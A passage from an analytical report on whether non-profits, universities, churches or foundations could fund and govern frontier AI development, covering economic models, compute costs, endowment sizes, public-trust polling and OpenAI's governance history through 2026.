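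*The finances of AI*, from Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. These figures are revenue, not profit, and both companies spend enormous sums. But founders who expect to earn on that scale have a strong reason to want to keep some of the money, which makes self-interest less likely to lead them to set up non-profit AI laboratories.

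### Salaries, shares, prestige and bystanders

The non-profit's advantage in this model depends on d being well below 1. An AI laboratory can pay its leaders millions in salary, which they can spend on whatever they like. If d were 0.9, the non-profit in the example would deliver quality of about 2.2, barely better than the company's 2.

Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that religious bodies run so many schools and hospitals partly because their rules restrict consumption, which makes perks less tempting. On this account, an AI laboratory might be very trustworthy if its staff lived under such rules, as monks do, but a church that hired engineers from the big laboratories would lose most of the benefit.

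Giving staff shares in a non-profit's subsidiary weakens the constraint further. A dollar saved is then worth a full dollar to them, so d is effectively 1. OpenAI first put a company under its non-profit in 2019, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Glaeser and Shleifer also warn that non-profit status is a valuable promise only if the founder can't later convert the organisation and keep the profits. They thought American law made the promise fairly credible, though they had mostly hospitals in mind.

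Prestige isn't in the model at all. Suppose that being first to a breakthrough brings the founder glory worth 1 for every unit of quality skipped. The non-distribution constraint does nothing about this, because nobody pays out glory in cash. The non-profit's quality in the example would fall from 4 to 2, which is where the company started. (The company's would fall to 1, so the non-profit would still be the more careful of the two.)

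Ambitious staff may push in the same direction. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argues that non-profits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives because they have no powerful shareholders, face no takeovers, and have boards that rarely answer to anyone outside. He saw significant signs of capture by elite workers in hospitals, museums, universities and the church. In an AI laboratory the elite workers are researchers, many of whom would like to run the largest experiments yet.

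The model fits worst when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, because the price reflects only what buyers care about. A hospital will pay more for accurate diagnoses, but few customers would pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same system to design a pathogen. If buyers place no value on a kind of safety, m is zero and the left side of the inequality in the example becomes −2, so no selfish founder would choose a non-profit, however small the market. An altruistic founder might still choose one, and would still take more care than a company, but someone other than the customers would have to pay for the extra care.

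Glaeser and Shleifer show that general donations improve a non-profit's quality, because a founder who already has more perks values extra ones less and has less reason to cut corners to get them. In their model, donors also give a dollar less for every extra dollar the non-profit gets elsewhere, though studies of real charities find a weaker effect. An AI charity that began selling subscriptions to pay for its computers should still expect some of its donors to leave.

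### Gans's race between a safe developer and a company

The economist Joshua Gans concluded that a well-meaning developer couldn't limit the harm from other developers' products.

In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, Gans chose assumptions that favour the developer of safe AGI. He assumed that AGI is possible, that a safe version is possible and cheap, and that some funders will give up profits to get it. The safe developer must break even and wants as little unrestricted AGI (AGI without the safety limits) in use as possible. Companies can also develop AGI, at considerable cost, and they care only about profit.

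The two sides then race to be the first to develop AGI. Once one has it, the other decides whether to enter the market. If it does, they compete for customers.

In an invented example of the race, 60 of 100 customers would pay 5 for either version, and the other 40 would pay 5 for the safe version but 9 for the unrestricted one. A company with no rival would sell the safe version at 5 and the unrestricted one at 9, taking in 660. The safe developer would sell only the safe version and take in 500. The company therefore has more to gain from winning and can afford to spend more on the race. The safe developer can't match that spending without breaking its budget, so Gans expects the company to win.

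The safe developer might still win by luck. A company that entered afterwards would sell only the unrestricted version, and the forty customers who want it would bring in at most 360. If AGI costs 400 to develop, the company stays out and the safe developer achieves its aim, but if it costs 300, the company enters. Gans thinks entry is more likely.

In this model, a company alone in the market offers a safe version so that it can charge more to customers who want the unrestricted version. Once a rival sells a safe version, the company drops its own and cuts the price of the unrestricted one, so more people end up using unrestricted AGI. The rival changes nothing if it keeps its price high, and makes matters worse if it cuts its price, because that pushes the company's price down too. A developer that cared about safety would foresee this and not try very hard to win the race.

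Gans later softened this part of his argument slightly. In his 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, he said that the safe developer had neither the incentive nor the ability to limit unrestricted products once it was competing with them. In the version that Management Science published in 2025, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, he allows that it could do so, but only at a prohibitive cost. The example shows roughly why. If serving another customer costs almost nothing, the company could cut its price nearly to zero, and the safe developer would have to pay each of the forty customers at least 4 to choose the safe version. A very rich foundation might fund these losses for a while, so dropping the break-even rule would weaken the result.

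A change in customers' tastes or in the law would be cheaper. If businesses preferred the safe version, perhaps because courts made them pay for harm done with the unsafe one, the company's larger prize would disappear. The argument would also fail if a licensing rule kept unsafe developers out of the market, since Gans assumes that anyone with enough money can enter. He concludes that lasting safety would need a global, government-run project.

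The model's split between safe and unrestricted products is too simple. Companies already restrict what their systems will do, partly to protect their reputations, so real products vary in how safe they are. A non-profit might also do good by publishing its methods. Gans allows for this when he says that a non-profit could, at best, make safe products easier for companies to sell.

In a 2026 study in Technological Forecasting and Social Change, Agafonow and Pérez analyze the race to AGI in terms of property rights, meaning who may use, control and profit from an asset. They compare the race to shepherds ruining a shared pasture by grazing too many animals, except that AI developers add a danger everyone shares instead of using up grass. They also compare OpenAI with the plain non-profit corporation, which some AI experts had suggested as a more trustworthy alternative, and find that OpenAI's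 arrangements for keeping investors out of its decisions did not work.

That finding about the hybrid gives a sponsor good reason to avoid selling stakes to investors, but no plain non-profit has had to restrain itself while leading the race, so nobody knows how well one would do it. Agafonow and Pérez don't rely on legal form alone. They also want governments to control advanced chips as tightly as uranium and allow only authorised laboratories to have them. Such a rule would remove the free entry that Gans's result depends on.

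### A training run is the cheap part

Frontier development looks affordable when judged by the cost of a single training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive run to date, which rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027, a sum several foundations could afford.

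But these figures include only the share of the chips' cost that corresponds to the part of their working life each run uses up, and a sponsor has to buy or rent the chips first. They also leave out the experiments that come before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up about 23% and 12% of this spending.

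A large computing cluster costs far more than a training run. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need five gigawatts, and that much capacity would cost $190 billion up front at today's price.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for its whole laboratory between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so a non-profit with few users could spend less.

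Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft share prospectus confidentially in June, but some of its costs appear in other companies' filings. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found a contract in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in two clusters. In another arrangement, a separate entity bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That entity has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

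Companies can therefore reach the frontier largely with outside funding, though they can lose a lot of it on the way. Epoch AI, citing The Information, gives Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for 2025 as a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. A charity has no shares to sell, so it would have to cover losses like these with gifts or loans.

### What the largest funds could pay for

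The New York Times reported on December 1, 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation was worth $167 billion, largely in OpenAI shares. The Latter-day Saint figure below comes from a former investment manager's complaint, which The Washington Post reported in 2019. The church does not publish a total. The other sums come from the organisations' own statements, converted to dollars and rounded. They date from different years, so the table is only a rough guide to what each fund holds now. The last column shows how long each fund would last if it spent $40 billion a year, Anthropic's current rate for compute, and earned no return.

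| Fund | Size | Date | 5% a year | Time at $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | December 2026 | $8.4 billion | 4 years 2 months |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | $147 billion | End of 2024 | $7.4 billion | 3 years 8 months |
| Latter-day Saint reserve fund | $100 billion | 2019 | $5 billion | 2 years 6 months |
| Gates Foundation | $77 billion | End of 2024 | $3.9 billion | 1 year 11 months |
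| Harvard University | $57 billion | June 2025 | $2.9 billion | 1 year 5 months |
| Wellcome | $50 billion | September 2024 | $2.5 billion | 1 year 3 months |
| Vatican | $4 billion | 2020 | $0.2 billion | 5 weeks |

Hardly any of this money is available for AI development. Donors have restricted most of Harvard's endowment to particular uses, and the Gates Foundation has promised to spend everything by the end of 2045, mainly on health and poverty. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's main asset is its controlling stake in the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose shares fell heavily in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation would have to sell OpenAI shares to pay for an independent laboratory, and if that laboratory competed successfully with OpenAI, the foundation's remaining shares would lose value.

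A sponsor with a $50 billion endowment that spends 5% a year, so that the endowment lasts indefinitely, would have $2.5 billion annually. That would cover Anthropic's compute for about three weeks, or its SpaceX contract for two months. Saving for a one-gigawatt data centre would take 15 years. Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. At those proportions, the sponsor would have about $1.3–1.8 billion a year left for hardware and energy after paying its researchers. If it divided that as OpenAI divided its research compute in 2024, it would spend $130–180 million a year on final training runs, less than the most expensive single run costs now.

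That budget would still support a serious laboratory some way behind the leaders. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million, a small fraction of what the endowment pays out. Followers can save money by learning from the leaders which ideas work, though three companies are too few to show how much. Some of the savings may also come from methods a charity would not want to use. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

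A sponsor willing to spend its capital could draw about $11.5 billion a year for five years from $50 billion, assuming a 5% return on whatever remains. That is less than a third of what Anthropic spends on compute alone. If the sponsor matched Anthropic's current compute spending, the $50 billion would last 15 months. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold each year, and if the sponsor had to keep up with that growth, its money would run out in about nine months. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would last less than a year and a half. Growth that fast can't continue for long, but all seven funds together hold only about $600 billion, while Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

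On these figures, the OpenAI Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Latter-day Saints could each fund a frontier laboratory alone for perhaps one to four years before running out of money, depending on how fast costs rise. The Gates Foundation, Harvard and Wellcome might each do so for about a year. None of the six could do it from a 5% payout, though all could afford to build specialised systems or models some way behind the frontier. The Vatican could not reach the frontier without a partner, and a 5% payout would roughly cover Z.ai's research compute but leave nothing for staff.

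To stay at the frontier, any of these sponsors would need paying customers, a company or a state. Relying on customers would best preserve a sponsor's independence, but it would then face the break-even rule in Gans's model, and its rivals could sell things it had promised not to sell. Renting computers from a company is also risky. Either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX on ninety days' notice, and SpaceX has its own AI laboratory. A charity on the same terms could lose its computers in three months if a competitor wanted them back.

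## Surveys of whom the public trusts to develop AI

However a sponsor pays for its computers, it will need customers to choose its model, donors to keep giving, and legislators to tolerate or fund it. Pollsters who measure this goodwill, or perceived legitimacy, have asked far more often about companies and governments than about charities or churches.

### A narrow lead for universities in 2018

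Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked about the longest list of possible developers. In June 2018 they asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various bodies "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Each person judged five bodies picked at random from 15, so only about 600 to 730 people judged each body. The table shows the results for seven of the 15.

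| Body | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence | Not too much or none | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| US military | 49% | 38% | 12% |
| Tech companies | 44% | 43% | 12% |
| International research organisation (such as CERN) | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Non-profit AI research organisation (such as OpenAI) | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| US civilian government | 30% | 57% | 14% |
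| Facebook | 19% | 68% | 13% |

A gap of five points could easily be due to chance because so few people judged each body. Universities were clearly ahead of the civilian government but level with the military, and the difference between non-profits and tech companies was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly a quarter of respondents had no opinion about non-profits. Among those who did have an opinion, 52% had at least a fair amount of confidence in non-profits, 51% in tech companies and 59% in university researchers.

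Zhang and Dafoe noted that the ranking resembled Americans' existing opinions of these institutions. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, large majorities trusted scientists and the military to act in the public's interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. People who had never considered who should build AI may simply have reported how they felt about universities or the government.

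Respondents may also have trusted a category more than its individual members. All five companies on the list scored below "tech companies", although Microsoft was only just below. Trust in "university researchers" might likewise be lower if the question named a specific university, such as Harvard.

### The picture since late 2024

Later pollsters worded the question in different ways. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) measures confidence in institutions to "develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans about only two institutions: US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" and the US government to regulate it effectively.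 Anthropic (2026) asked whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) covers trust to use AI responsibly, not to build it.

| Survey | Fieldwork | What the figure counts | Universities or experts | Companies | National government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, advanced economies | November 2024 to January 2025 | Moderate or high confidence | At least 78% | 64% | 58% |
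| University of Melbourne and KPMG, emerging economies | November 2024 to January 2025 | Moderate or high confidence | At most 88% | 84% | 65% |
| Anthropic, 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | November to December 2025 | Trust | 43% | 15% | 20% |
| Pew Research Center, US adults | February 2026 | At least some confidence | No question | 33% | 25% |
| Morning Consult, Americans | 2026 | Trust minus distrust | −3 | −14 | −28 |

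The surveys' questions are worded too differently to compare figures down the columns, but universities or experts came out ahead of companies in every survey that included them. In the global study, "companies" means big technology companies. The study also counts "moderate" confidence, the middle of a five-point scale, as confidence. Without those answers, the figure for big technology companies in advanced economies drops from 64% to 30%.

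The university's advantage was also much larger in advanced economies, where it was at least 14 points, than in emerging ones, where it was at most 4. More than 90% of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies, compared with 46% in New Zealand. The survey's examples of such companies included Huawei and Tencent, so Chinese respondents may have been thinking of Chinese firms. Still, a charity offering an alternative to Silicon Valley may find that much of the world is already fairly confident in big technology companies.

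People in the global study judged their own country's universities, so their answers don't show how Indians or Brazilians would regard a consortium of American and European universities.

In February 2026, 59% of Americans told Pew Research Center they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, however, reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen. In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats became more sceptical of the government than Republicans were over the same period, which suggests that confidence in the government depends partly on who is in office. When the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults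 in September 2026 which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

The Cicero Institute's *2025 National AI Poll* (2025) asked American voters to choose whom they trusted most to develop advances in AI: "the government, technology corporations, or credentialed scientists and researchers". Scientists and researchers came first with 38%, according to Echo Group. Only 6% chose the government, including 7% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats. However, "credentialed scientists" is a flattering label that also describes many of the people who work at technology corporations.

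### Trusted to judge AI or to build it

People trust non-commercial bodies most when the question is about oversight. Fathom (2025), a non-profit, interviewed over 2,000 Americans and found that they trusted independent experts far more than government or industry to oversee AI. Fathom's *AI Governance* lists non-profits and independent experts as the groups people most trust to make sure AI has guardrails.

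This may not help a non-profit that wants to build AI. People presumably trust independent experts partly because they have no product to defend. A university that released a frontier model would have a product to defend, and might lose some of the trust it had earned as a critic. A pollster could test this by asking half the sample about university researchers who evaluate AI and the other half about those who build it.

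In March and April 2025, RAND researchers asked 2,000 American adults about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who picked one of the listed arrangements, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

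Sargent and colleagues treat people who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is a reasonable guess, but some of them may have wanted a university, charity or church, and the list included none of these. The popularity of partnerships is more useful to a non-commercial sponsor, because it suggests that a university might win more acceptance as one member of a group than on its own, though nobody asked that directly.

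The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to covering the systems a frontier sponsor would build. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It described "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled people across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds them, then asked who should decide whether and how to develop each. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places for both, and the companies building the technology came fourth.

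Unlike other respondents, people who knew least about what AI can already do trusted the companies most. A sponsor that relied on distrust of companies would therefore appeal mainly to better-informed people.

Thirty percent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 64% either took that view or wanted it proven safe and controllable first. Almost two-thirds also thought the concentration of power in whoever creates it was a good reason not to develop it, an objection that would apply to a foundation as well as a company.

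### Members and outsiders

None of these pollsters asked about a church or other religious body building AI, but they did ask about Pope Leo XIV, who published an encyclical on AI in 2026. A YouGov poll for The Economist, taken from May 29 to June 1, found that his net favourability was plus 37 points, the highest of the public figures it covered, according to Catholic Review. In the same poll, 61% agreed with one of his views on AI, and 65% thought the technology was advancing too quickly. Some of those people may like the pope because he urges caution, and he could lose their support if the Vatican set out to build a frontier model.

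A church's members often trust it, but outsiders can support its leader even more strongly. Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) puts his approval among American Catholics at 78%, down from 84% in August 2025. The Common Sense's *Pope Finds Stronger Support Among Atheists and Democrats Than Among Catholics* (2026) reports that result from an April 2026 poll, taken when the church was criticising the American role in the war in Iran. Outsiders who liked the church's position on the war might feel differently about a model trained on its teaching about sex or divorce.

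A church could also meet reluctance from its own members. In the 2018 survey, Christians were less supportive of developing AI than people with no religion, even after Zhang and Dafoe adjusted for age, education, income and several other characteristics.

Trust in universities is also divided. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed over whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. University sponsorship could therefore make AI a more partisan issue.

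*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that a panel of American adults surveyed from 2023 to 2025 rated AI scientists below both scientists in general and climate scientists. The main reason was a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. People who trust a university's cancer researchers may therefore trust its AI laboratory less.

Trust in AI companies varies more with income than with any of these other factors. Morning Consult found that adults earning over $100,000 trusted them by a net 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them by a net 22. A charity looking for people who want an alternative would probably have more success among the poor than among the professionals who usually sit on charity boards.

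### What people have in mind when they answer

Before giving their opinion of AI, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents read about five uses for it, drawn from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. Many probably pictured university researchers building something of that kind. Support for development fell from 41% to 31% when the same people considered machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Respondents weren't asked whom they trusted to develop such machines, so the 50% who trusted universities may have been trusting them to build something much less capable.

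The Future of Life Institute avoided this problem by describing the systems first, but it asked who should decide about them. A respondent who wants scientists to decide whether anyone builds superhuman AI may be hoping they will decide against it.

Trust can also mean confidence in a developer's motives or in its ability. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and, separately, whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. It scored "yes" as 7, "not sure" as 4 and "no" as 1, then averaged these answers with a third, more general rating of trust in companies. The average can therefore be the same for someone who doubts only developers' motives and someone who doubts only their ability.

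For a non-commercial sponsor, this distinction could matter more than the total. People might believe that a church means well and still doubt that it could keep a dangerous model under control. In that case, hiring engineers would raise their confidence more than another statement of values. A foundation with excellent engineers and a secretive donor would have the opposite problem, with people doubting its intentions rather than its competence.

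People may care more about safeguards than about who the developer is. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if its operators used measures such as monitoring, human intervention and clear accountability. Such measures are easy to agree with, but Anthropic's survey got similar answers when it asked Americans to choose what would best ensure that AI serves humanity. The most popular answers were legal liability for AI companies (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%), both of which either a charity or a company could adopt.

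Popularity in a poll does not give a sponsor a mandate. In 2018, 40% of respondents had confidence in a non-profit developer, but the question named OpenAI as the example. OpenAI put a company under its non-profit the following year, and those respondents had no way to withdraw their confidence.

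## The record of OpenAI as a non-profit sponsor, 2015 to 2026

At the time of Zhang and Dafoe's survey in June 2018, OpenAI was a charity with no outside investors. By May 2026 the charity owned about a quarter of a company that was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's history is probably the best test so far of whether a charity can keep control of a frontier AI project. It is also unusually well documented, because a lawsuit by one of the founders made private messages and sworn testimony public.

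### The founding promises and the Charter

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. OpenAI (2015) promised "value for everyone rather than shareholders" and argued that freedom from financial obligations would let it concentrate on doing good. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its legal commitment was looser: as Aprill, Loui and Horwitz note in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024), the certificate of incorporation said only that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and then offered GPT-3 only to paying customers, which violated the intent of its early promises more clearly than their wording.

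The first donors committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years. Musk gave $38 million, less than 4% of the announced total, before he stopped, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The founders soon decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise large sums and attract the best people. Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

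That same year OpenAI published its Charter, which promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

In its Charter, OpenAI offers to stop competing with a rival in some circumstances, an offer few organisations have ever made. But OpenAI itself would judge the rival's values and chances, and another clause conflicts with the offer. It states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. An organisation that believes this will need a great deal of money, and will probably be slow to decide that a competitor deserves to win.

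The promise to step aside still stands in a limited sense. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI's company adopt the Charter in 2025. However, the company's certificate of incorporation does not include the promise, so *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) argues that it is not legally binding. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out the company's current approach, and Euronews (2026) noted that it does not mention stepping aside for anyone.

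### A company with a ceiling on profits

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money and keep its mission first. It created a new kind of company, a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could own stakes. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower caps for later ones. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit.

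The non-profit also kept legal control. It wholly owned a holding company that ran both the partnership in which staff and investors held their stakes and the operating company beneath it, in which Microsoft held its share. Investors had no vote on how to run the business. OpenAI warned them in the paperwork that the company might never make a profit and suggested that they think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

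A cap of 100 times the original investment is generous. Someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion, and until then would gain from extra profit just as an ordinary shareholder would. OpenAI designed the cap for a world in which AGI earned almost unlimited sums. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* states that the cap was meant to remove the temptation to "capture value without bound" and take catastrophic risks along the way. The columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), imagined the board paying the protesting investors their capped return, dismissing them, and going back to running OpenAI for humanity.

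The design covered the years before that day in much less detail. In 2019 the company had about 100 employees and intended to work only on new technology, "not commercial products". Four years later it had about 770 employees and was offering ChatGPT.

### Five days in November 2023

The non-profit's board had six members in November 2023, including its chair, Brockman, and the chief executive, Altman. The board could dismiss the chief executive. Its members owed their duties to the charity's purpose, not to investors, who had no board seats.

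Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior managers had also raised concerns. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Another director, Helen Toner, denied that the board wanted to slow OpenAI's work and said the issue was whether the board could supervise the company. If these accounts are right, the directors were doing their legal duty. Aprill and her co-authors reached much the same view.

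On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo announced that Altman was leaving. He had not been "consistently candid" with them, according to OpenAI (2023). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman decided to leave too. Microsoft had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours its lawyers had done the work to set up a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, The American Bazaar reports.

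Nadella and other investors spent the weekend trying to get both men rehired. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring them back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch who favoured a more cautious approach to AI. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman itself.

By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier, signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

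On Tuesday, Altman discussed a new board by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Nadella opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following year. GeekWire reports that Altman proposed Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo that evening, and those three became the board. Altman returned as chief executive, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

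A sale of employees' shares was also at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that the deal was in jeopardy if Altman stayed away, and that some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board. Fortune (2023) heard that a venture capital firm had helped draft the employees' letter.

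Aprill and her co-authors remark that the letter might have meant more if the signatories had not stood to gain financially. That seems fair, though it does not show that they were insincere. The board had told them almost nothing, and many probably believed the letter's claim that the directors lacked competence and judgement.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

The board had the only legal right to decide who ran OpenAI. Other people had the things it needed to make the decision stick.

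| Who | Legal say over the chief executive | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The non-profit's board | Could appoint and dismiss | Name a replacement, and hope that people would work for one |
| Employees | None | Leave together for jobs that were already waiting |
| Microsoft | None | Hire the staff and carry on with technology it already had rights to |
| Other investors | None | Call off the share sale and write down their holdings |

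The directors' legal authority did not change between Friday and Tuesday. If they had held out and every signatory had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but it would have had only 23 employees. Microsoft would have employed the rest and kept its existing rights to OpenAI's technology. Asked later what would have happened if OpenAI had imploded, Nadella said, "We have agency", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

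The directors also weakened their own position. Nadella says they never gave him a specific reason beyond the public statement, and they appointed an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back. With a written case and a successor who supported the decision, the board might have kept more of the staff, though it would still have been asking them to risk a very large payout.

Musk's lawyers argued that the text messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no seat. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. The board did have that legal freedom, but when the messages were sent, three of the four directors who had acted without consulting Microsoft were about to lose their seats.

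### What the Foundation owns and controls now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business and to turn the non-profit into an ordinary charity for health care, education and science. After nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general, it settled on a different arrangement. On 28 October 2025 the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old and new structures.

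| | 2019 design | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Unlimited |
| The non-profit's share | A reported 2% or so, plus all profits above the caps | About 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | Ahead of profit in safety and security decisions only |
| The non-profit's control | Managed the company | Appoints the company's directors and can stop a release on safety grounds |
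| AGI | For the non-profit to govern | No special right |

When the deal closed, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of shares, and would do so even if it held 5% of the ordinary stock. Fortune (2026) described the Foundation as having ceded 74% control, but 74% is the share of the company that others own.

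Shareholders can, however, remove directors with two-thirds of the votes, but they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so this power is more useful to shareholders for punishing a director they think cares too much about the mission than for taking over the board.

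The mission's narrower role probably matters more. Before the deal, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) warned in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose, even if a non-profit appointed them. The final terms forbid this on safety and security issues, but not in decisions about lobbying, prices or which customers to serve.

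### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded a non-profit that works on the same problem. Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. OpenAI explains in *Our structure* that it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance".

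The Foundation's board would need six votes to replace the company's directors if they put revenue ahead of the mission. Kolter and Christiano could supply two, but the other four would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board and would be voting against it. In 2023, the directors who dismissed Altman included three with no job at OpenAI and no shares in it. Olson, in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026), sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal.

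Several directors also have interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreement, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI power. Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

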